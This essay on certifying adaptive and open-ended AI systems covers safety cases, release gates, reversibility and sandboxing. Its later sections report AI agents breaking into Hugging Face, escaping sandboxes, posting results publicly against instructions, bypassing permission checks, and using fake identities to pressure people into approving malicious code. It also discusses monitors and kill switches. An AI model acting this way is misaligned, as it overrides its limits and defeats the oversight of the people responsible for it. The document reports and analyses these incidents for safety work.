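| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, after assessment | Yes, with a new assessment for substantial unplanned changes | Planned changes and the resulting performance |

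### What an open-ended system could declare

A change control plan works if reviewers can tell on the day of approval what later versions will be like, at least in the respects that matter. Using the notation from the definition of open-endedness, let the reviewer's knowledge stop at approval, time 0, and let $c$ be the largest prediction error she can accept. She then needs

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(0,T)]\le c\quad\text{for every later version } T.$$

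An open-ended system can meet this condition only if the added surprise shrinks toward zero. Otherwise the system will eventually exceed any limit the plan sets. Its maker can't list the changes in advance, because a change the maker could already describe would not be much of a discovery.

However, $\ell$ covers only what the reviewer has chosen to predict, which for the scan reader needn't include the network's weights or how it recognizes a bleed. The network could discover a sign of bleeding that no radiologist knows about, and the plan would allow it, because the tests count how many bleeds the software finds. If the network became able to detect tumors, the company could not offer that function under the plan, because the plan contains no test for tumors. The plan therefore permits new methods only for the functions it declares, which is enough for a narrow optimizer that keeps improving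 and for an open-ended search whose results all serve one fixed purpose.

A maker might try to get around this by declaring that the system may take on any new job once it has written a suitable test and passed it. The regulator would then have to judge the system's ability to write tests for jobs that nobody has thought of.

### Safer systems that the rules may keep out

These rules can lead to deaths if they delay a system that is safer than what people use now. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification in Europe and the US could delay beneficial AI or make it too expensive to introduce. They work for aerospace companies, which would gain from easier approval, but their examples include finding casualties in difficult conditions and detecting unexpected obstacles. Freezing a system also has risks. If a hospital buys a new type of scanner, frozen software for reading scans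 may start to miss bleeds that adaptive software would have learned to find.

EASA acknowledges that some AI can improve safety in ways conventional methods can't, but holds that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The main argument for this position is that, without evidence, a regulator can't tell a safer system from one that only looks safer.

How much evidence is enough should depend on how dangerous current practice is. Suppose the existing system causes 10 deaths a year, and the new one would cause 5 if it works as hoped and 50 if it has a hidden flaw. If $q$ is the probability that it works, it is expected to save lives only if

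$$5q+50(1-q)<10,$$

so the regulator must be at least 89 percent confident. If the existing system causes 40 deaths a year, 22 percent is enough. A flat ban on learning in service ignores this difference. It does little harm in passenger aviation, which is already very safe, but could do much more where the current alternative is poor.

The objection is also weakened because makers can often get most of the benefit from frequent updates. The hospital with the new scanner needs a retrained scan reader within weeks, and the change control plan allows this if the maker has declared that type of scanner. Learning without a check between changes has a clear advantage only if the system must adapt faster than anyone can test an update.

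### Certification that continues through a system's life

Some regulators and researchers want to replace one-time approval with approval that must be repeatedly renewed. The FAA mentions active monitoring and recurrent certification as possible requirements for learning AI, which might need new regulations. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes a method for continuously assuring safety in aviation.

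*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests writing a contract for each component that learns. The contract would state the conditions under which the component should work, such as a minimum camera image quality, and the requirements its output should then meet. Engineers would issue a new version of the contract when the model, its data or its surroundings change. A Simplex arrangement, with a monitor and a verified backup, would protect the system while it runs. The paper still lists certification over the whole life cycle as an open research challenge.

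Software companies can already automate part of this. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies on putting responsible AI principles into practice. In some of the systems it covers, developers translate legal and safety requirements into rules that a computer can check. The release system then blocks any update that misses a safety threshold or whose origin it can't verify. But many of the studies only propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic production settings.

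An automatic block of this kind amounts to a change control plan that a computer enforces. It could make weekly or even daily updates practical, but it can't detect a hazard that nobody has written a rule for. Continuous certification of an open-ended agent would also need people who keep looking for new hazards and can suspend the approval when they find one.

### Learning in service at level A

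To get approval for in-service learning at level A, an applicant would first have to show that a frozen network can meet level A. In 2025 the committee behind ED-324 had no agreed guidance for levels A or B, and in 2024 the FAA thought harmonized methods for highly critical learned systems might take three to five years.

The applicant would then have to declare limits on the learning: which parameters may change, by how much, from what data, and under what conditions the learning must stop. An onboard checker would have to check each change before it affected the flight, and engineers would have to assure the checker to level A as well. The most suitable evidence would be a proof that every network within the declared limits is safe, like SafeAdapt's but for a real aircraft. Flight hours without failures couldn't provide the evidence needed.

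If the applicant instead relied on a monitor and a backup controller, the FAA would ask why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the primary system. A good answer might be that the backup can land the aircraft safely but uses more fuel or can't complete the route. The applicant would also have to show that the aircraft could switch to the backup at any point in the flight.

If aircraft software kept learning in service, every aircraft in the fleet might run a different version, and investigators would need a record of which version was running at the time of an accident. The manufacturer would also have to accept responsibility for behavior learned after the aircraft left the factory, since the FAA holds designers accountable for their AI unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else.

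A realistic first application would probably avoid most of these demands. A learning system could adjust the engines to save fuel, while a conventional level A system kept every command within safe limits. If engineers could show that no command within those limits is dangerous, the regulator might assign the learning system a level much lower than A. This would set a useful precedent for learning in service, but the regulator would not yet have approved it at the highest criticality.

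## Certifying the trained system or certifying the training process

The FAA expects to have to assure the learning itself for systems that learn in service, which would change what it approves. In product certification, assessors examine and approve one finished system, whereas in process certification they examine the procedure that made it, and their approval extends to later systems made by the same procedure.

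Let $T$ be a training procedure, and let $r$ stand for everything that can differ between runs, such as the random numbers. With $h$ for harm and $\epsilon$ for the accepted limit, someone who certifies the product of run $r_0$ claims only that

$$h(T(r_0))\le\epsilon,$$

while someone who certifies the process claims that

$$h(T(r))\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every } r,$$

or at least for nearly every one. The claim about the process is much harder to support, but assessors need to establish it only once, as long as the procedure stays the same.

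### Qualifying a compiler or checking its output

Programmers have long faced this choice with compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by giving them randomly generated programs.

One remedy is to qualify the compiler and then trust its output. DO-330, the aviation standard for qualifying software tools, sets its strictest requirements for tools that could put an undetected error into the most critical software. Xavier Leroy and colleagues went further with CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code requires. Yang's group tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found wrong translations only in parts that the proof didn't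 cover.

The alternative is translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998. A separate program compares each compiled program with its source and tries to prove that the two behave alike. The compiler can then have bugs, because the check will reject a bad translation. Thomas Sewell and colleagues did this for the seL4 kernel, so the kernel's proof no longer had to assume a correct compiler.

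Aviation mostly relies on checking the output. Engineers test the compiled program itself, and at level A they must do extra work on any machine code they can't trace to the source code.

The better choice depends partly on how long the compiler stays the same. Suppose it costs $Q$ to qualify a process that makes $m$ products before it changes, and $c$ to check one product. Qualifying the process is cheaper if

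$$\frac{Q}{m}<c.$$

A compiler may translate thousands of programs before its next release. A search that rewrites its own code after each result produces only one result per version ($m = 1$), so the assessors have to start again every time.

AI training also lacks a definition of correct behavior, which both methods need. A compiled program can always be checked against its source program, which defines what it should do. Training code defines how to search for a network but not how the network should behave.

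### Why certify the product

One reason to certify the trained system is that it, rather than the training process, flies the aircraft or reads the scan. A careful process doesn't guarantee a good product, and some good products, such as NASA's evolved antenna, came from messy processes. The process may also be impossible to follow. A search may discard a million candidates before reaching one result, and an assessor with a complete log of them may still be unable to explain why that result works.

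A known mistake in the training process doesn't always damage the trained system either. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses how OpenAI accidentally let automatic graders see some recent models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, during training. This could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make its real intentions harder to monitor. OpenAI examined the models and argued that the mistake had not damaged monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed. An assessor who had looked only at the training process might have rejected usable models.

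### Why certify the process

The best argument for examining the process is that tests cover so little of a complex product. Makers of sterile injections have a similar problem, because testing a vial for bacteria uses it up. If 1 percent of the vials in a large batch are contaminated, a test of 20 vials will miss the contamination 82 percent of the time. Regulators therefore also require evidence that the sterilization process works.

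Tests of AI models can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and released to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not detected, and OpenAI paused access while it wrote new ones. Fast release schedules make this problem worse because a new version may arrive before testers have finished with the old one.

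Assessors also need to know about the training process to interpret their tests, because the share of passing models that are dangerous depends on how the models were trained. Suppose a process produces a dangerous model in one run out of ten, and product tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models and pass every safe one. About 2.2 percent of the models that pass are then dangerous. If the models were trained on similar tests, so that the tests catch only 10 percent of the dangerous ones, the figure rises to about 9 percent, but a model that passes looks the same to the testers in both cases.

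However, reading the procedure isn't always enough. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that inserts a back door into the program that checks passwords. It also detects when it is compiling a new version of itself and adds the same behavior to it, even though the source code of both programs looks clean. Someone who certifies a process that builds its own successor must therefore also examine whatever built the current version.

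### When training invents its own tasks

Open-ended training makes it harder to certify either the trained system or the training process. Runs can diverge from the same start, so one good result is weak evidence about the next. After 20 safe runs in a row, the upper bound on the share of dangerous runs is still 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 299 safe runs, and nobody can train the largest models that many times.

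Reviewers can inspect a fixed set of training tasks before the run begins, but they can't inspect tasks that the search hasn't generated yet. They can review the rules for generating tasks or put a filter between the generator and the learner, but both checks may miss a harmless-looking task that teaches something dangerous.

Product assessors also have fewer criteria to test against. They can check whether a Go program wins at Go, but a system like POET has no final objective for the result to meet, because the search continues until someone stops it. Assessors can still test for particular harms, such as attempts to leave a sandbox, but they may not know which skills the system has learned.

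An authority could still certify some claims about the process because they hold whatever the search discovers. These include the confinement that propose-and-vet depends on, for example that candidates have no network access and that the search can't alter its evaluator. Each result would still need its own approval.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, began with arguments about the trained system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one. If neither is true, the developer could argue that the system can be trusted not to cause one or, for much more powerful systems, rely on the judgment of AI advisers that have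 proved credible.

Buhl and colleagues likewise used deployment as their main example, but noted that a safety case could also inform a decision to start training. They insisted that a safety case must argue that the risk is acceptable, not just that a design meets a standard or that the developer used the best available tests. They traced this idea to accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, after which critics said that following design rules hadn't made companies assess safety thoroughly.

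Safety engineers have since objected that this work uses the name of their method but omits much of its content. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because of the decisions engineers made while designing it, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash." They think AI developers mostly argue that a model is safe to release because tests at the end of development found nothing wrong. They want the safety case to cover earlier choices too, such as whether to change the training data so that the model learns less about weapons, or whether to build an architecture whose reasoning is harder to read.

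They want one argument that covers both the training process and the trained system, rather than approval of the process in place of the system. They criticize a later paper by Hilton and colleagues for dividing the work into pieces, such as a separate safety case for pretraining.

The comparison with aircraft is weakened by the fact that AI developers often don't know what a change in training will do to a model's behavior, whereas engineers know fairly well what a thicker spar does to a wing. A record of careful decisions is good evidence only if someone understands how those decisions affect the result.

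Updates also make certification harder. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that conventional safety cases assume engineers can freeze the approved configuration. A hospital or government office that builds on another company's model can't do this, because the company may change the model without telling anyone. The paper offers reusable patterns for safety cases, including one that covers updates and redeployment for systems that keep evolving. Like UL 4600, it also ties the claims in a case to live measurements. Its case study, a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, illustrates the approach, but one such study can't show whether these safety cases predict failures. A tender system is also much easier to monitor than an agent that invents new skills.

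### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" because it doesn't yet know how to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

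The proposal moves assurance earlier because models can now do harm before release. In July, during tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the company's network restrictions. A safety case written just before deployment would have come too late to prevent either incident.

A safety case for training therefore has to show that the run itself will not cause harm. It can also supply evidence about the finished model, but whether that model is safe is a separate question. A strong sandbox, for example, limits what a model can do during training but provides little evidence of how it will behave outside the sandbox.

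The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should keep training from rewarding bad behavior by reviewing the training data by hand and with AI agents, and by penalizing models that exploit flaws in their tasks. They should track whether models recognize when they are being tested, and keep the chain of thought hidden from automatic graders. To test containment, they should have partly trained models attack the sandbox. They should also monitor the training run live and store an unalterable record of the agents' actions.

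IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run. A run should pause automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. Developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models.

Most of these practices are sensible, but by Buhl and colleagues' standard, a list of practices isn't a safety case without an argument that following them makes the risk acceptable. In the thezvi post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger calls the full version a good aspirational list but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The post also quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI treats training as something that must go ahead while it tries to minimize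 incidents. Heelan would let a company train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. The blogger would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they keep the kind of division between stages that Feakins and colleagues dislike.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification. These are the company's own accounts of its procedures, and its training pauses are better evidence that it will sometimes stop.

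Outsiders will soon examine some of the claims. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements with four assessors, whose early work is meant to complement the safety cases. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
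- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about incentives concerns the training process, while those about tests and internal use concern the trained system, so Apollo could check whether the two kinds of evidence agree. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The assessors' access may include source code, training data and saved versions of models. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions.

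On 30 November OpenAI extended the principle to the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would give developers a common scale, but a model could become more dangerous through new tools or more practice without getting better at predicting text.

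### Gates written before the feature

For systems that modify themselves, one proposal is to fix the tests before the system changes. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, requires every new capability to pass an automatic test that people wrote before they built it. The system must also keep passing all the earlier tests. Soni tried this on Antahkarana, his own software for running AI agents, with six gates:

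| Gate | What it has to show | Result reported by Soni | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | People can reconstruct any past decision from the records | Replay and rollback worked | 20 |
| G8 | Malicious instructions never cause a real action | Blocked 432 of 432 attacks | 16 |
| G9 | The risk filter learns without becoming more permissive | Missed detections fell from 50–67% to 0 on three test sets | 13 |
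| G10 | A supervisor can stop any agent within one time step | No actions after a stop command | 14 |
| G11 | Customers' data stay separate, and tampering shows | Blocked access across customers and located the tampering | 14 |
| G12 | No action bypasses the control system, which may also revise its own policy | No bypass in the model, and one stricter rule adopted | 18 |

The control system scores each proposed action for risk. If it allows the action, it issues a single-use token, and the tools that carry out actions accept nothing else. Soni wrote a simplified model of this arrangement and had a program check all 291 states that the model can reach. Across those states, no action happened without a valid token, no token worked twice, and no agent acted after a supervisor had stopped it. Soni also tested whether the checker could detect faults by giving it three deliberately broken versions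 of the model, and it found the flaw in each.

The system may tighten its own policy without permission, but a person must approve any loosening. In the demonstration, it lowered its threshold for notifying people from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. Over six further releases, the whole test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests while the original safety rules stayed the same. One of those releases added three capabilities without needing a new rule. A later gate let a small model improve from 20 to 70 percent accuracy on held-out questions but rejected a change that only made the model more confident.

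This is encouraging for open-ended systems, since the rule about tokens applies to every action, including unforeseen ones. But the check doesn't cover the learned part that scores the risk. If that part gives a dangerous action a low score, the action gets a valid token without the system breaking any rule. A stricter system isn't always safer either, because a ventilator controller that blocks a necessary pressure change could kill the patient. Like a change control plan, the gates cover only capabilities that people thought of in advance, so an unexpected one would have to wait until someone wrote a test for it.

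Soni acknowledges that all the results come from his own test suite. He had planned an open challenge for outside attackers and a long deployment with preset failure limits, but neither was complete when he wrote the paper. The proofs cover only small models of the software, and the accuracy result comes from a single run on real hardware.

### Assessing versions, updates and descendants

Tests fixed in advance don't show how a system drifts. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) want assessors to track safety through a system's whole history. Their running example is a coding agent that gets around a permission check to finish a job. If the agent doesn't save the workaround, the failure ends there. If it saves the workaround as a skill, it will reuse it in later tasks, and a model trained on those tasks may learn it too.

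They divide the assessment into four parts. A state is one version of the system, which assessors can test like any other product. An update is a change that the system accepted. A trajectory is a long series of updates, and a lineage includes everything that descends from a version, such as copied skills and models trained on its output. For an update, the change in measured risk is

$$\Delta r_t=r(S_{t+1};J^*,E^*)-r(S_t;J^*,E^*),$$

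where $S_t$ is the version at time $t$. The judge $J^*$ and test environment $E^*$ must stay fixed, because otherwise a more lenient judge could make a worse system look better.

Tracking changes across many updates matters because the effect of a single update may be too small to notice. If the rate of harmful actions starts at 1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each update, testers would need about 163,000 trials of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the first increase. After 50 updates the rate would be 6 percent, and testers would need only about 210 trials of each version to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the latest version and the original, but by then the system may have been doing more harm for months.

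Gong and colleagues also suggest ways to examine the process directly. Assessors could start two identical copies of the system, let one keep learning, freeze part of the other, and later compare their risks. They could also rescore rejected updates to see which kinds of updates the system tends to select. If two proposed updates have harmful-action rates of 10 and 30 percent and the system always picks the second, selection has raised the rate from the proposals' average of 20 percent to 30 percent. To test recovery, assessors could introduce a bad influence, remove it after the system has learned from it, and see whether the harm persists.

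The paper organizes other people's results and reports no new experiments, so nobody has shown that the full assessment works. Gong and colleagues list the main gaps. Updates that are safe individually may be unsafe in combination, and assessors may not see every descendant. They also don't know how independent a judge must be from the system it judges, a question that matters most when both keep changing.

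### Whether process evidence predicts failures

The choice between certifying products and certifying processes depends on whether failures vary with the training procedure or with the individual run, which researchers could measure. They could take ten training procedures, some with planted faults such as leaked tests or unreviewed tasks, and run each six times on small systems. One team would see only the training records, another would test only the finished systems, and a third would do both. Each team would submit sealed predictions of which systems will fail and how. New testers would then search all 60 systems for failures with equal effort, and people would use the systems in a sandbox for several months.

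If $p_i$ is the failure rate of procedure $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all ten, the share of the variation that comes from the procedure is

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

Suppose 30 systems fail. If they are all six systems from each of five procedures, $\rho$ is 1, and certifying the process makes sense. If three systems from every procedure fail, $\rho$ is 0, and knowing which procedure produced a system doesn't help determine whether to trust it. The researchers would have to allow for chance, since six runs give only a rough estimate of each procedure's failure rate.

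A high $\rho$ wouldn't be enough, because assessors must also be able to recognize a bad procedure before it produces failures. The team with only the training records would show whether they can. If the third team predicts no better than the team that tested the finished systems, the records add nothing to product tests. Half the procedures should use fixed tasks and half should invent their own, because process evidence that works well for ordinary training may fail for open-ended training.

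Small systems may not behave like frontier models, so assessors with access to a large developer should try a version of this too. Apollo, for example, could record its judgment about training incentives before seeing any test results, then compare it with the failures people find over the following year. One company's models would give only a few data points, but data from several companies over several years might show whether a clean training record makes later failures less likely.

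## Reversible and containable consequences as the test for tolerating surprise

An open-ended system will probably do something that nobody foresaw, however carefully people examine it and the process that trained it. This suggests a criterion for high-stakes use based on consequences: people can tolerate unpredictable behavior if they can confine or undo its worst effects with acceptable effort and loss. Two of the conditions for propose-and-vet, a confined search and repairable errors, are applications of this criterion.

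An effect is containable if it stays within a boundary that people set beforehand. It is reversible if people can restore a state about as good as the one before. When a rocket engine explodes on a test stand, the engine is lost, but blast walls protect everyone outside, so the damage is irreversible but contained. When a bank credits the wrong interest to ten million accounts, the error isn't contained, but the bank can reverse it by correcting every balance the next day.

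Let $E$ be the set of effects that a system could have. For an effect $e$, let $k(e)$ be the loss if people only confine it, and $u(e)$ the loss if they undo it, including any harm before they finish. Either is infinite if people can't do it. The system meets the criterion if

$$\sup_{e\in E}\ \min\{k(e),u(e)\}\le B,$$

where $B$ is the largest loss people would accept. The formula contains no probabilities, which suits a system whose behavior nobody can forecast, but it does assume that people know roughly what effects are possible.

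### Why the same odds can favor acting or waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why irreversible choices call for extra caution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area whose value is uncertain. Development can't be undone, so preserving the area for now keeps both options open. If people will learn more about its value in the meantime, waiting is worth something even to someone who doesn't mind risk, because they can still act on what they learn.

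Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it goes wrong, which costs 5 if people can undo it and 200 if they can't. They could also wait for a test that costs 2 and always reveals whether the action would go wrong. The expected values are:

| Choice | People can undo a failure | People can't undo a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 |
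| Wait for the test | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |

The odds of failure are the same in both columns, but they favor acting in the first and waiting in the second. In general, if a failure has probability $q$ and costs $L$, a decisive test that costs $c$ is worth waiting for when

$$qL>c.$$

With these odds, that means any failure that would cost more than 20.

Reversibility also makes it less important to get the odds right. If no test is available, acting is better than doing nothing as long as

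$$q<\frac{10}{10+L}.$$

If people can undo a failure at a loss of 5, acting benefits them on average as long as it fails less than two times in three. If the loss is 200, the limit is about one time in 21. Someone who believes the probability of failure, $q$, is 0.1 when it is really 0.4 would still gain on average in the first case. Assessors of an open-ended system are likely to make errors of this size, so they have more reason than most to insist on reversibility.

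The calculation overstates the value of waiting because it assumes a decisive test, and no real test is decisive. If the test misses 35 percent of the failures, waiting for it is worth nothing in the irreversible case, and tests are most likely to miss surprising failures. Waiting can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies before regulators approve a drug that would have helped. People can learn some things only by acting, which is a reason to begin with a small trial they can stop, as drug developers do.

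### Effects that outlast a recall

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a small drug-discovery company whose software normally avoided toxic molecules. For a conference on the control of chemical and biological weapons, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new and had higher predicted toxicity. The researchers didn't make any of them, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right.

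While the list was only on the company's computers, its owners could undo the whole experiment by deleting a file, which would not have been possible if they had published it. The software would have behaved identically in either case, so an assessor who looked only at the search could not have told whether the result was reversible.

A case from 2026 shows how little time there can be to recall a published result. An OpenAI model trained for long tasks found a faster way to train a small language model. It had been told to report the result only inside the company, but it got past its sandbox's restrictions and posted the result in a public competition. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one from a competing company's model, Claude Opus 4.7. This training method was harmless, but a dangerous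 formula could spread in the same way.

Living things are even harder to contain or remove because they reproduce. The cane toads that Ecoffet and colleagues mention were deliberately released in Queensland in 1935, and their descendants have since spread across much of northern Australia. The ancestors of the "killer bees" were confined to experimental hives in Brazil until 1957, when some swarms escaped after a beekeeper removed the screens that held back the queens. If a population doubles every year and the cost of removing it rises in proportion, waiting ten years to start makes the job about a thousand times as expensive. The toad release was probably no longer reversible by the time people realized they wanted to reverse it.

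Small reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible change. Suppose a hospital hands one more task to an AI system every month, and could take each new task back the next day. After ten years, the staff who knew how to do the work by hand have left, the hospital has stopped training replacements, and switching the system off would close the wards, though nobody ever approved that outcome. Over much shorter periods, OpenAI noticed that its long-running model sometimes took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together had a result no one would have approved. The company now has a monitor that checks the whole series and can pause the session. The hospital would need a comparable safeguard, such as a yearly exercise in which the staff work without the system.

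### Impact measures

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to build a preference for reversible actions into an agent's reward. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty for closing off possibilities. Let $s_t$ be the state after the agent's action and $s'_t$ the state if it had done nothing. Let $R(x;y)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 for never to 1 for at once. The penalty is

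$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\{R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\},$$

an average over all states $s$ of how much harder each has become to reach.

A robot has to cross a room with a crate in the way. On the shortest route, it pushes the crate into a corner and can't get it out. If the crate could otherwise have ended up on any of nine squares, and $R$ counts only whether a state is reachable, the robot can no longer reach about eight-ninths of the possible states. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the crate along a wall and can push it back, so it loses none. If the penalty has enough weight, the robot takes the longer route without having been told anything about crates.

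Choosing what to compare the agent's action with is harder than it looks. If the comparison is with the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted gives it a reason to undo its own good work. It might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent hadn't acted. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

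Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a different penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). They give the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalize any action $a$ that changes how well it could pursue them:

$$\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|,$$

where $Q_i$ is the value the agent could expect under goal $i$ and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from collecting power it doesn't need for its task.

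Both methods avoided damage in small grid worlds, but the penalty covers only effects that the agent's model of the world includes. If the model records where objects are but not who has read which document, leaking a secret incurs no penalty. Krakovna's basic version counts every state equally, so it penalizes losing access to a thousand arrangements of crates more than causing one death. Each comparison also starts from the current state, so a limit on the penalty per step doesn't limit the total, the same problem as in the hospital example.

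Turner's penalty also conflicts with open-ended discovery, because it penalizes changes in what an agent could achieve, and an agent that keeps inventing things keeps making such changes. A heavy penalty would stop much of the discovery, while a light one might let a harmful change through. It makes more sense to penalize the agent's effects on the outside world and leave it free inside a simulator, which then has to be properly sealed.

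### Sandboxes in 2026

Events in 2026 make it hard to assume that a sandbox will contain a capable agent. An early sign came from OpenAI's long-running model, which OpenAI says often kept looking for a way to act outside its sandbox, while previous models stopped when they met a restriction. The restrictions had seemed adequate because nothing had tested them so persistently.

The Hugging Face incident was much more serious. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July and says OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual guardrails because the company expected them to stay in the sandbox. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*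 (2026) reports that OpenAI later said retrospective testing indicated that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, it would have been worth keeping such safeguards on inside the sandbox.

Other laboratories had similar problems. An article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) reports that a Meta model in development broke into another organization's system after an outside testing company set up the test incorrectly. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. A confined system may therefore also try to get out through the people it can talk to. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*,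 by a manager at a security company, separates incidents in which models broke through isolation from those in which people mistakenly left a route open while telling the model it was in a simulation. The second kind is better evidence about the people who set up the tests than about the models, but a safety case has to allow for both.

OpenAI responded by slowing its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the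 computing cost of the model use it covers.

On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet again. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the kill switch failed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, links the second training pause to the failure of the upgrades made after the first incident.

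The delay matters because the cost of undoing a failure includes the harm that accumulates before anyone stops it. If a fault does harm at a rate $\rho$ per hour, people take $D$ hours to stop it, and the repair costs $C$, then

$$u=\rho D+C.$$

With $\rho=1$ and $C=3$, a fault that people stop after two and a half hours causes a loss of 5.5, while one that runs for six days causes a loss of 147. Given the odds and the test from the earlier example, acting first makes sense only if people can stop the fault within 17 hours. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends as much on the operators and their monitors as on the action itself.

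### Developments since October

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that frontier training restarted on 1 October, without internet access. Models now practice on a stored copy of parts of the web. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the new setup. The agents found ways out of sandboxes and ways to communicate across boundaries that should have separated them. According to Business Standard, they also found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. OpenAI says it fixed what they found and that no route to the internet was trivial to exploit while hiding from its monitors. These findings are more useful than a report of no weaknesses would have been, because they show that the attackers were good enough to find some, although they don't show that the attackers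 found them all.

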